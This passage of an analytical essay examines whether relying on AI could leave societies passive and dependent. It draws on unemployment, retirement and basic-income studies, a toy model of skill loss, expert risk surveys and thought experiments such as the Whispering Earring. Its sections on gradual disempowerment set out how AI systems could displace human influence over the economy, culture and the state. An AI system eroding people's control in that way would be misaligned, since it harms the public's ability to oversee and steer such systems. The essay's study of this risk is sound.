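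Loss of income cannot explain why husbands and wives in the same homes behaved differently. The women had lost factory work too, but they still had to cook, mend clothes and make the relief money last, and they kept their sense of time. Many wanted to return to the factory even though their days there had been harder, and several said this was not only for the money. The men had few tasks that anyone depended on, which suggests that their passivity came from losing a daily structure and useful work.

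Jahoda and colleagues also classified families by attitude. They estimated that 23 per cent were "unbroken", meaning that they still made plans and looked for work. Another 70 per cent were "resigned". These families looked after their homes and children and were fairly calm, but had no plans or hopes. The remaining 7 per cent were "broken", meaning that they had despaired or had stopped making any effort.

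Income also differed between the groups. Unbroken families averaged 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, resigned families 30, despairing families 25 and apathetic families 19. These averages don't show that low income made families give up, since families that had given up might also have earned less from odd jobs. But the unbroken families, who still made plans, had only four schillings more than the resigned families, who had stopped, so poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

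Resigned families come closest in this literature to Tocqueville's calm, well-managed citizens, but they still had decisions to make, such as whether to buy sugar or saccharine and whether a child's shoes could last another month. They lacked money, work and any prospect that their efforts would succeed. The rules also punished initiative, since anyone who took a casual job while drawing relief could lose the relief.

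Some activity recovered. The village theatre club put on four productions in 1929, just as the factory closed, and ten in 1930. The wrestling and football clubs shut down and then started again. The study also missed some of the most energetic villagers, because about sixty people had emigrated, most of them under forty. Jahoda later argued that besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, social contact, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. If she was right, a society that paid its citizens well but had no use for their work would have to provide these other benefits in some other way.

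### Retirement

Retired people lose their work but usually keep an income, a respectable position and control over their own lives. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. People did worse on memory tests in countries where pension rules encouraged earlier retirement, but those countries also differed in many other ways, including education. Norma Coe and colleagues (2012) instead used early-retirement offers from American employers, which gave some workers a reason to retire unrelated to their health. They found no harm to office workers' thinking, and possibly some benefit for manual workers.

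Baowen Xue and colleagues (2018) followed 3,433 British civil servants before and after retirement. Their verbal memory declined 38 per cent faster after they retired, but the other abilities tested showed no clear change of this kind.

These studies, often cited as evidence that people need the demands of work, use memory tests, which measure ability. Someone who recalls fewer words may be as eager as ever to travel or run a club, so evidence on what retired people do is more relevant. Peter Eibich (2015) compared Germans just below and just above the ages at which they could draw a pension, and found that retirement led people to exercise more, sleep longer and feel healthier. By exercising more, at least some of them used their freedom to do something that took effort.

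### Lottery prizes and a guaranteed income

Studies of lottery winners help test whether people work only because they have to. Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao (2004) surveyed 117 American winners and found that about 85 per cent had kept working. Winners who answer surveys may be unusual, but official records show a similar pattern. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedish winners reduced their earnings only modestly, and by similar amounts whatever their age, sex or education. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues found a larger reduction among American winners, whose households earned about $2.30 less a year for every $100 won.

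A lottery prize arrives once, and people who buy tickets may differ from those who do not. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that avoids both problems. Two American non-profit organisations randomly chose 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined, and their average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40 per cent.

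The people with the larger payment worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the others, a reduction of around 5 per cent. Their employment rate was 3.9 percentage points lower, according to a 2025 revision that combined surveys with official records. Earlier summaries, such as Digital Government Hub's *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, give a difference of about 2 points.

Leisure increased more than any other use of time. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for a job or self-improvement. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but no more likely to start one. They did not gain further qualifications overall, though there were signs that younger recipients studied more. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but not in the second or third.

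These results do not support the hope that free money would lead to many new projects. They also give little support to the fear that security makes people idle, because most recipients went on working almost as much as before. The reduction in work grew during the study, which might mean people were gradually withdrawing, but it seemed to shrink again as the payments neared their end. Recipients knew the money would stop after three years, so they had good reason to keep their jobs, and a lifelong income might reduce work more.

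Other American trials do not show a general decline in work either. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, found that the payments raised the share of people employed by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials. Many of these were small, so the larger trial is a better guide to the effects of a substantial payment.

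Lottery prizes and cash payments reduce the need to work, but they give people more to decide, such as whether to move house or leave a bad job. Their effects are evidence against the idea that comfort alone makes people passive, but they provide very little evidence about people who are comfortable because something else decides for them.

### The mouse colony

Popular accounts of a society ruined by comfort often cite a colony of mice. In *Death Squared* (1973), the researcher John Calhoun describes putting four pairs of mice in a pen with plentiful food, water and nesting material and no predators. The population grew to about 2,200. Females then neglected or attacked their young, and some males, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", stopped fighting and mating and did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. Breeding stopped and the colony died out.

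The colony's collapse may not predict human decline, because the mice had abundant food but were also crowded and could not leave. Calhoun blamed the collapse mainly on crowding, which left young mice with no place in the group. To test whether abundance did the damage, he would have needed similar colonies with equally plentiful food and far fewer mice. Disease or inbreeding could also have contributed, since this was a single colony descended from eight animals. Nobody had taken decisions away from the mice, so the experiment did not test whether that causes passivity. Crowding may also affect people differently, as the psychologist Jonathan Freedman found in experiments in the 1970s that crowding by itself did them little harm.

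### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that whole nations would soon have too little to do. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high. People would then work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mostly out of habit. He dreaded the adjustment, because people had been trained for so long to strive and not to enjoy. As a warning, he pointed to the wives of rich men, who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing to replace them.

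Keynes was roughly right about how much richer people would become, but he overestimated how much less they would work. Average income per person in Britain and the United States is now about five times its 1930 level, or somewhat more, but people with jobs work only about a quarter fewer hours a year. Some may keep working to buy goods that Keynes did not foresee. Others may be competing for status, a desire he recognised could be endless, or may have employers who do not offer short weeks. Many well-paid people work long hours, even though they could most easily afford to stop.

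People have nevertheless gained some leisure. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst (2007) estimated that between 1965 and 2003 it rose by six to nine hours a week for American men and four to eight for women. Americans spent much of the extra time watching television. This partly supports Keynes's worry, although people tired from work may use a free evening differently from people with the whole week free. Keynes's age of leisure has not arrived, so no one knows how people would cope with it.

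### Whether people look for challenges

Self-determination theory gives a reason to expect people to stay active. Its founders, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, argue that people have a basic psychological need to feel that their actions are their own (autonomy), to do things well (competence) and to have close ties with others (relatedness). When these three needs are met, people tend to seek out new and difficult things because they enjoy them, as amateur mountaineers and people who learn a language for pleasure do.

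Deci (1971) gave students puzzles to solve and then left them alone with the puzzles and some magazines. Students who had been paid for each solution tended to spend less of this free time on the puzzles than unpaid students. In 1999 Deci, Ryan and Koestner pooled 128 experiments and found that expecting a reward for a task generally reduced people's later interest in it. Some psychologists dispute how common the effect is outside the laboratory. But the students who kept working on the puzzles with nothing to gain are direct evidence that people don't need to be forced to make an effort.

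Deci and Ryan would expect people to lose motivation if a society met all their material needs but left them with nothing difficult to do well. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* pooled eight studies of people in aged care and found that those who felt more controlled had somewhat lower overall well-being (a correlation of −0.16). The link was stronger for psychological well-being (−0.28) and absent for physical well-being. These are correlations, and illness could make residents both more controlled and less happy. Several of the studies also counted lack of motivation as a sign of being controlled, so they cannot show that control causes passivity.

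In this theory, people can also be autonomous without making every decision themselves. A resident who asks a nurse to choose her lunch because she would rather finish her painting is acting autonomously, but she would not be if the nurse chose the same lunch without asking her. The theory therefore predicts that the effect of delegation depends on whether people wanted to hand over the decision and whether they still have something they care about doing.

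## Could individual reliance become the lasting dependence of a whole society?

A society can keep a skill that most of its members lack. Few people can deliver a baby, land an airliner or restart a power grid after a blackout, but enough can do each for everyone else to rely on them. When many people lose a skill or stop using it, their society becomes dependent only if the remaining experts also retire without successors or lose the means to act on what they know.

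As Russell points out, each generation has to learn such skills from the last. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who could restart its grid by hand, spread evenly across thirty-year careers, so that about 33 retire each year. If the country stops training replacements, it still has 667 after ten years, and probably no one notices a difference. After thirty years it has none. No engineer has forgotten anything, so experiments that test people before and after they use AI would never detect the loss. New generations can also rescue a society, because they can learn a skill their parents let lapse, as long as someone or something can still teach it.

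### Who trains the next experts

Many professions train beginners by giving them routine work. A junior lawyer checks contracts, a junior accountant reconciles accounts, and both gradually learn to notice when something is wrong. The work also helps pay for the training. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee £40,000 a year, and she does routine work that would otherwise cost the firm £35,000. Training her costs the firm £5,000 a year. If an AI system can do the same work for £2,000, training her costs £38,000. The firm will still want experienced lawyers in ten years, but it can hope to hire them from other firms. If every firm relies on this instead of training its own, there will be very few to hire.

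When people expect machines to take over a job, employers may spend less on training and fewer students may choose it, even before a machine can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The resulting shortage of workers gives employers another reason to automate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls a classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. But people do not always act on such predictions. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but hospitals continued to train them.

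American hiring figures provide some indirect evidence that beginners are losing opportunities. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate, a shortfall of 4 to 5 per cent. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios article about the report, write that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Reduced hiring especially hurts people looking for a first job, so it threatens training more directly than an equal number of layoffs spread across all ages.

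In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021 to 2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. An industry that normally had 200 entry-level postings in every 1,000 would now have 184 to 194. A fall of that size would make a profession somewhat smaller in twenty years but would not end it.

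AI may also explain only part of the gap. Irwin and Brown note that the researchers also cite higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The trend may already be turning. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance and professional services led job openings in October. The share of American jobs that were vacant had risen to 4.6 per cent, from 4 per cent in December 2025, although employers were not yet hiring any faster. None of these figures measures expertise. People may develop similar judgement without a first job at a bank, and may learn little in that job if AI does the work that used to teach them.

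### Organisations that cannot go back

An organisation can become dependent even if its staff lose no skill. Suppose 50 clerks in a benefits office decide 500 claims a day, under rules short enough to memorise. The office then installs an AI system and keeps five clerks. Because the system can apply any number of rules, legislators add hundreds of exceptions, each of them reasonable. If the system fails, the five clerks are still competent, but they could decide only 50 claims a day under the old rules, and nobody can apply the new ones by hand. To manage without the system, the office would need more staff and a simpler law. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that whole legal systems could develop this way, until citizens need AI to understand their own obligations.

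The competition that Hendrycks and colleagues describe can make it risky for a company even to try returning to human decisions. If its rivals do not do the same, it may lose its customers before its staff have regained their skills. Its managers may believe that everyone would be better off if all companies kept people in practice, but they cannot bring this about alone. States have the same problem with their own rivals.

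Competition does not always prevent people from maintaining skills. Airlines compete with each other, but they all pay to train and test their pilots because regulators require it and no airline can undercut the others by skipping it. A rule like this is harder to establish between hostile states, which have no common regulator and may not trust each other to comply.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how a temporary improvement in a system can lead to dependence that outlasts it. The numbers are invented, so the model illustrates a mechanism and does not forecast anything. Let *S* be a population's average skill at some kind of decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *p* be the share of those decisions that people practise by making them themselves. In each period, skill changes by

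0.3*p*(1 − *S*) − 0.1*S*

The first part is learning. People learn more when they practise more, and less when they have less left to learn. The second part is the tenth of existing skill that the population loses in each period, through forgetting and retirement. Skill stops changing when the two parts are equal, which happens at

*S* = 0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 0.1)

If people make all the decisions (*p* = 1), skill settles at 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If they make a tenth of them (*p* = 0.1), it settles at 0.03/0.13, or about 0.23.

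Now suppose people can use a system whose decision quality is measured on the same scale as their own skill. They delegate nine tenths of their decisions whenever the system scores higher than they do, and otherwise they make every decision themselves.

Initially, people's skill is 0.75 and the system's quality is 0.6, so they ignore it. When its developers raise its quality to 0.8, people begin to delegate, and their skill falls towards 0.23. Later the quality returns to 0.6, perhaps because the company that runs the system has cut its costs. People continue to delegate because 0.6 is still much better than 0.23, even though they were right to ignore the system when its quality was 0.6 before. They would take their decisions back only if its quality fell to about 0.23. At any quality between 0.23 and 0.75, the population could be either practising or dependent, according to what happened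 earlier.

The table shows that the length of the improvement also matters.

| Periods since quality rose to 0.8 | Skill if quality returns to 0.6 after two periods | Skill if quality returns to 0.6 after three periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

After two periods, people are still slightly better than a system of quality 0.6, so they resume practising and recover. After three periods, they would be slightly worse than the system and would never recover.

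In the dependent state, people make sensible choices and still end up worse off. Before the improvement, average decision quality was 0.75. Once the system's quality has returned to 0.6 and people's skill has settled, the average is about 0.56, because the system makes nine tenths of the decisions at 0.6 and people make the rest at 0.23. Even if the system had stayed at 0.8, the average would have settled at about 0.74, slightly below the original, because people would have become much worse at the decisions they still made.

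This result depends heavily on the assumption that people compare the system with their current skill, not the skill they could regain. If they made every decision themselves for three periods, their skill would rise from 0.23 to 0.44, then 0.56, then 0.64, and they would again have no reason to use a system of quality 0.6. The dependence is reversible, but people would have to accept three periods of worse decisions to reverse it. A patient government might do this, but a company with impatient rivals probably could not.

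The model also assumes that people learn nothing from the decisions they delegate. If studying the system's advice taught them as much as making more than half the decisions themselves, their skill would stay above 0.6, and they would stop delegating when the system's quality fell back. The model further assumes that people go from delegating nothing to delegating nine tenths of decisions as soon as the system is slightly better. If they instead increased their delegation gradually enough as the system's advantage grew, there would be no trap, and their skill would recover whenever the system's quality fell.

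The model is too optimistic because it assumes that people can relearn a skill at the same rate however few experts remain. If they can learn only from people who already have the skill, the learning part of the formula is multiplied by *S*, and skill dwindles towards zero whenever people make less than a third of the decisions themselves. This version is closer to Russell's fear that a society which stopped teaching its know-how would struggle to start again.

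Krakauer's model of competence and reliance has a similar trap, so the idea does not depend on these particular numbers. We don't know whether real societies behave this way, because the experiments on skill do not show how fast capable adults lose or regain an ability, and nobody has measured either rate for a whole profession.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment can happen without people losing any skill. In the model, a population that never stopped practising would still perform worse than a system of quality 0.8, so an employer would choose the system. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on this kind of replacement. They think the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and none of them can function without human work and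 thought. If AI replaces that work, the second reason disappears, and people will also find it harder to steer all three.

About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, who spend much of it on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work, wages will no longer be people's main source of income. Dividends or government payments might keep people comfortable for a long time, but a growing share of the economy would serve the needs of AI systems. In a more extreme version, people could no longer afford enough land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages first rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

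On culture, they point out that ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write stories, give advice and keep people company, and they could eventually pass ideas to one another without people. A harmful ideology could then survive the ruin of its human followers. People might also find AI companions more patient and affectionate than other people, and come to get most of their news, art and friendship from machines. Whether beliefs could become locked in depends partly on how AI systems learn from people.

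States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives citizens bargaining power, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and are less accountable to their people. Norway is an exception, since it was a well-established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and remains one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a windfall, although Norway also continued to need its citizens to work and pay tax.

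Only some of this argument depends on people being passive. A cheaper machine can replace even a skilled and ambitious worker, so the economic part does not depend on passivity. The cultural part requires people to accept what the machines provide and stop making and choosing culture for themselves. The state could stop needing even active citizens, but they would keep their votes for some time afterwards, and a government could ignore them more easily if they no longer cared to vote. Evidence that people stay energetic and curious while using AI would therefore weaken the cultural part considerably and the economic part very little.

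### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that accounts like this include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People have responded to past technologies by organising, protesting and passing laws, and they often resist what they feel threatens their freedom. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds, so later adopters have time to learn from earlier ones' mistakes. Jedlička cites Roland's argument in *War and Technology* (2016) that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

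Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to weaken. Companies that profit from AI would spend some of their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and governments could use AI to predict unrest and stop it early. They also say that people can still intervene, so they do not treat the outcome as inevitable. Jedlička is probably right that a change this large would provoke serious conflict, and expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval. But resistance can fail, so the objection is stronger against scenarios in which people drift contentedly into dependence than against the claim that they could end up without influence.

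Kulveit and colleagues also argue that relying on one part of society to correct another would only move the problem. If AI takes people's wages, for example, an elected government could tax the AI's owners and share out the money. Governments now depend on their citizens' taxes, but citizens would then depend on the government's payments, and they would have lost much of their power to make it keep paying.

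The experience of retired people suggests that this need not happen. Many live largely on state pensions, yet politicians compete for their votes and are often afraid to cut their benefits. Pensioners have allies among workers who expect to retire one day, and a population in which hardly anyone worked would have no such allies. Even so, people who depend on state payments can keep a great deal of power over the state while their votes count.

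A related objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, however much work machines did. Kulveit and colleagues answer that voters could keep this power in name only. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until neither they nor voters had much effect on the result. This part of their argument about the state is the closest to delegation by individuals, because a minister who approves an AI-written bill without reading it acts much like a clerk who approves invoices unread.

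For owners, Millidge gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a very strong position. This shows that wealth does not guarantee lasting power when the economy changes quickly. But the aristocrats lost to other people, over several generations, and many of them stayed rich. They also owned mainly land while industry was growing faster, whereas investors today can buy shares in the companies that build AI. Ownership may be a weak protection mainly because most people own very little.

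Perhaps the most interesting objection is that good AI systems would warn people. An adviser that served its user's interests would point out that the user was losing a valuable skill, or that a policy would leave citizens powerless. In the skill model, it could tell people that three periods of practice would make them better than a system of quality 0.6. The trap depends on people overlooking this, so a credible warning might be enough to free them.

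A warning is less useful when people already understand the danger but cannot avoid it alone. An adviser might tell a company director that if every company replaced its staff with AI, people in general would lose their influence. The director could believe this and still replace the staff, because refusing would ruin the company and do almost nothing to prevent that wider loss. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that society can drift away from human interests even if each AI system does what its user asks. To prevent this, competitors would need an agreement that all of them would keep. Trustworthy advisers could help them negotiate one and check that everyone complied, and Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates and better tools for bargaining. The objection therefore gives a reason to think that future societies might handle the problem of competition better than past ones,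 though it does not remove the problem.

### What a panel of experts expected

Few people have tried to quantify any of this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks from AI over the following five years. They judged how severe the harm was likely to be from each risk they knew well, and chose the three risks from the whole list that concerned them most.

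"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity. The study offers two possible explanations. Risks may seem more worrying to people outside the relevant field, or experts may have been worried about something the severity scale did not capture. The second explanation is plausible because the scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, damage to infrastructure and violations of rights, but not the loss of knowledge or initiative. Five years is also a short time for this kind of harm, since five sixths of the engineers in the power grid example would still be at work.

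The study treats "loss of human agency and autonomy" as a separate risk, and 127 of the experts (47 per cent) said they had expertise in it. The risk was not among the top five by either severity or concern. Assuming that governments and organisations took practical, affordable steps to reduce the risks, the experts still gave every risk, on average, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Loss of agency was not among the five risks they put above 10 per cent, so their average estimate for it must lie between about 5 and 10 per cent.

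These percentages are easy to misread because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. A society could suffer any of these without becoming permanently dependent on anything. The experts had also chosen to take part in a study of AI risk, and according to the study, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

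In written comments, one of the experts put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10 per cent if nothing changed and 5 per cent with practical precautions, and gave gradual disempowerment as a reason for not going lower. Another expected people to rely so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong, which is close to Kaczynski's prediction.

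The panel as a whole was more worried about competition and power than about reliance. It gave the race between AI developers and states an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk, and gave the concentration of power 3.47. It estimated that, if nothing changed, the race had about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the concentration of power about 18 per cent. Both dangers could arise without people becoming less skilled or less willing to make decisions.

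## If people are comfortable, what has been lost?

The last claim in the chain is that the comfortable outcome, in which people are content but have little left to decide, would be bad. Asking people whether they are happy cannot settle this, because critics and defenders of such a society disagree about what makes a life go well.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" for what makes a life good for the person who lives it, and they usually sort theories of it into three kinds. Hedonists think that only pleasure and the absence of pain count. They could object to the comfortable society if people there were secretly bored, or if its systems were likely to fail. If people there enjoy their lives as much as anyone now does, a hedonist would have no objection.

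Some philosophers think this makes hedonism too easy to satisfy. Kraut (2024) discusses J. M. E. McTaggart's puzzle about an oyster-like creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but lives for an extremely long time. If a splendid human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year for 90 years and the oyster enjoys one unit a year, the oyster's total equals the human's after 9,000 years and then exceeds it. A hedonist who adds up pleasure has to accept that the oyster has the better life. Most people find this hard to believe, which suggests that they value something besides the total amount of pleasure.

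On desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. A man who wants a garden full of roses can have one by doing whatever a system tells him, but if he wants to become a good gardener, obeying instructions may never get him there. Passive people, however, may have stopped wanting anything that the systems cannot provide, and then all their desires are satisfied. Some defenders of these theories count only the desires that people would have if they were well informed. On that version, something has been lost only if well-informed people would want more than comfort, and critics and defenders of the comfortable society disagree about that too.

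Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement. People in the comfortable society could have plenty of friendship, but probably less knowledge and achievement than they might have had. Whether their lives are worse overall depends on how much each item counts. A theorist who values friendship far more than achievement might judge their lives better than those of busy professionals today.

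### The Whispering Earring

*Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott Alexander, 2012) tells a short story, now known as "The Whispering Earring", about a life that hedonists would admire. A magic earring advises its wearer. Its first advice is always to take it off, and if the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it. It then recommends whatever will make the wearer happiest, whether that is succeeding at work or doing a poor job and going home to bed. Its advice is not always the best possible, but it is always better than the wearer's own idea.

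At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it recommends a bedtime and a breakfast, and finally it directs individual muscles in a language of hisses and clicks that the wearer follows by reflex. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted obeying it or was glad to have disobeyed. Most end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. A sage questions the priests who prepare the dead for burial. They admit that the wearers' neocortexes, the part of the brain most involved in reasoning and planning, had wasted away, while the parts that control reflexes had grown. The sage talks to the earring for two hours, then recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

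Readers disagreed about the story at once. One did not care who was living such a successful life, as long as someone was. Alexander replied by asking whether that reader would swallow a parasitic worm that ate the brain, took over its goals and lived much the same life, only better. Another reader thought the wasted brain made the earring too easy to refuse, and proposed a pair of glasses instead. The glasses would make a swindler look like a swindler, add an annoying voice to a bad career move, and make salad taste amazing. A knob would set the strength of the effect. Wearers would feel that they were making every choice themselves, and it would be much harder to say what they had lost.

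Alexander explained in a later post, quoted by a reader in an online discussion of *The Whispering Earring*, that the parable was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself". He did not intend it as a warning against technology, but many people now read it as a parable about AI advisers.

### Does the wearer survive?

In 2026, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued about whether the earring destroys its wearer. One contributor thought the wearer survives. They reasoned that by the end, the wearer has lost the brain tissue that supports memory, language and planning but still leads a coherent human life, so the information that makes this possible must be in the earring. On this reading, the earring is like the "jewel" in Greg Egan's science fiction, an implant that learns to imitate a person's brain so well that surgeons can remove the brain. The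 contributor also cited the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity.

Critics replied that the jewel makes the decisions a person would have made, while the earring makes better ones. One pointed out that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the program Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess. Another said that a scientist who can predict an ant's behavior does not have an ant living inside him. A third suspected that the earring would preserve a wearer's quirks only while they contributed to happiness.

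The argument that the wearer survives in the earring does not distinguish well enough between having information about a person and being that person. A nurse may know exactly what will calm a patient with advanced dementia, but the patient does not survive in the nurse's mind. The earring also gives good advice from the start, when the wearer's brain is intact and nobody would say that the wearer exists in the earring. For the wearer to survive there, the earring would have to take over the wearer's own memories and ways of thinking, not just predict what will please. The story leaves open whether this happens.

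If the critics mean that making better decisions turns someone into a different person, their argument is too broad. People decide better when they grow up or stop drinking, and they remain themselves. The contributor who defended the earring takes stimulants for ADHD and sees his more focused self as the same person with fewer obstacles. But someone on stimulants still weighs reasons and can decide to stop the medication, while a wearer in the last stage does neither. That difference is a better reason to think something has been lost, though a follower of Parfit could still reply that the weighing now happens in the earring.

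People who delegate decisions to real systems keep their brains, so there is no serious doubt that they survive. Anything they lose must be part of how they live.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people should plug into an "experience machine" that would give them any experience they desired. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone could plug in, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after others. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. He suggested that people want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If so, hedonists are wrong to think that only experiences matter.

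Most people asked about Nozick's experience machine say they would refuse it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of participants turned it down in a study by Dan Weijers, and 71 per cent in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

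Felipe De Brigard tested whether people refuse because they value reality or because they are attached to the life they already have. He asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for three versions of the question:

| What students learned about their real life | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
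| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality as much as their refusal of Nozick's machine suggests, far more than half should have left for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) restates the argument and adds the example of people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. De Brigard's results suggest that familiarity has a strong influence, but it cannot explain everything, because about half of the students in two of the versions were willing to give up the only life they had known.

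Weijers tried to remove the effect of familiarity by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed himself far more in the machine. Of 82 participants, 54.5 per cent thought the machine was the better choice for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that people might value reality and still think Boris's extra happiness mattered more. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose the real one.

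Rowland did not let participants answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a severe flaw. But participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most people therefore seem to value reality somewhat for its own sake. The experiment can't show how much, since even a slight preference for reality would decide between two equally happy lives.

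Hindriks and Douven's results bear more directly on the comfortable society. When they replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that increases pleasure but leaves people's perception of the world as it was, the share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. People in the comfortable society are not deceived about where they are or who loves them, so their situation is closer to the pill than to the machine, and some of the aversion to the machine does not apply to them.

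### Real results, delegated choices

Suppose a woman opens a clinic by following a system's advice at every step. Unlike in the experience machine, her clinic and patients are real, the patients get better, and the colleagues who admire her are real people, so she has not lost contact with reality. But it is unclear how much of the achievement is hers, because she signed the lease and hired the nurses but did not work out what to do.

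Nozick also imagined an improvement on the tank, a "result machine" that would bring about in the world whatever its user would have brought about. He found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". The earring is close to a result machine, but its wearers achieve more than they would have alone.

Credit for an achievement comes in degrees. A man who hires an architect but chooses the site and rejects two designs deserves some credit for his house. The woman deserves some for the clinic if she saw that her town needed one and cared enough to start the project. If the system also suggested the clinic, and she agreed only because its suggestions always turn out well, she contributed little beyond consent and labour. The patients have no reason to mind, but whether she has lost anything depends on whether achievement is good for people in itself, and four accounts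 differ on this.

### Mill on choosing a plan of life

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people develop their minds by choosing. Someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the ability to imitate, while someone who chooses it himself has to observe, judge, look ahead and stick to his decision. These abilities grow stronger with use, as muscles do. Mill thought that adults should draw on what others have learned, but interpret it for themselves and decide which parts fit their own circumstances and character.

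Mill considered a nearly identical case. He accepted that someone might be guided along a good path without any of these abilities, but asked what that person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He also imagined automatons that could build houses, grow corn and fight battles, and thought that exchanging even the imperfect people of his own time for them would be a considerable loss.

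Part of Mill's case for making one's own choices is practical, because customs can be mistaken or can suit most people but not a particular person. A system that knew each person extremely well would remove much of that worry. It would not address his claim that a developed mind is good in itself, or makes a better kind of happiness possible. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed asking people who know both kinds of happiness which is better. People who had delegated their decisions since childhood would know only one kind, so their contentment would not answer him. But they could fairly say that the people Mill would ask were biased by their own upbringing.

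Mill's argument also allows a great deal of delegation. A plan of life concerns what work to do, whom to live with and what to believe, and people can still choose these for themselves while a system handles their shopping, tax returns and route home.

### A kind master

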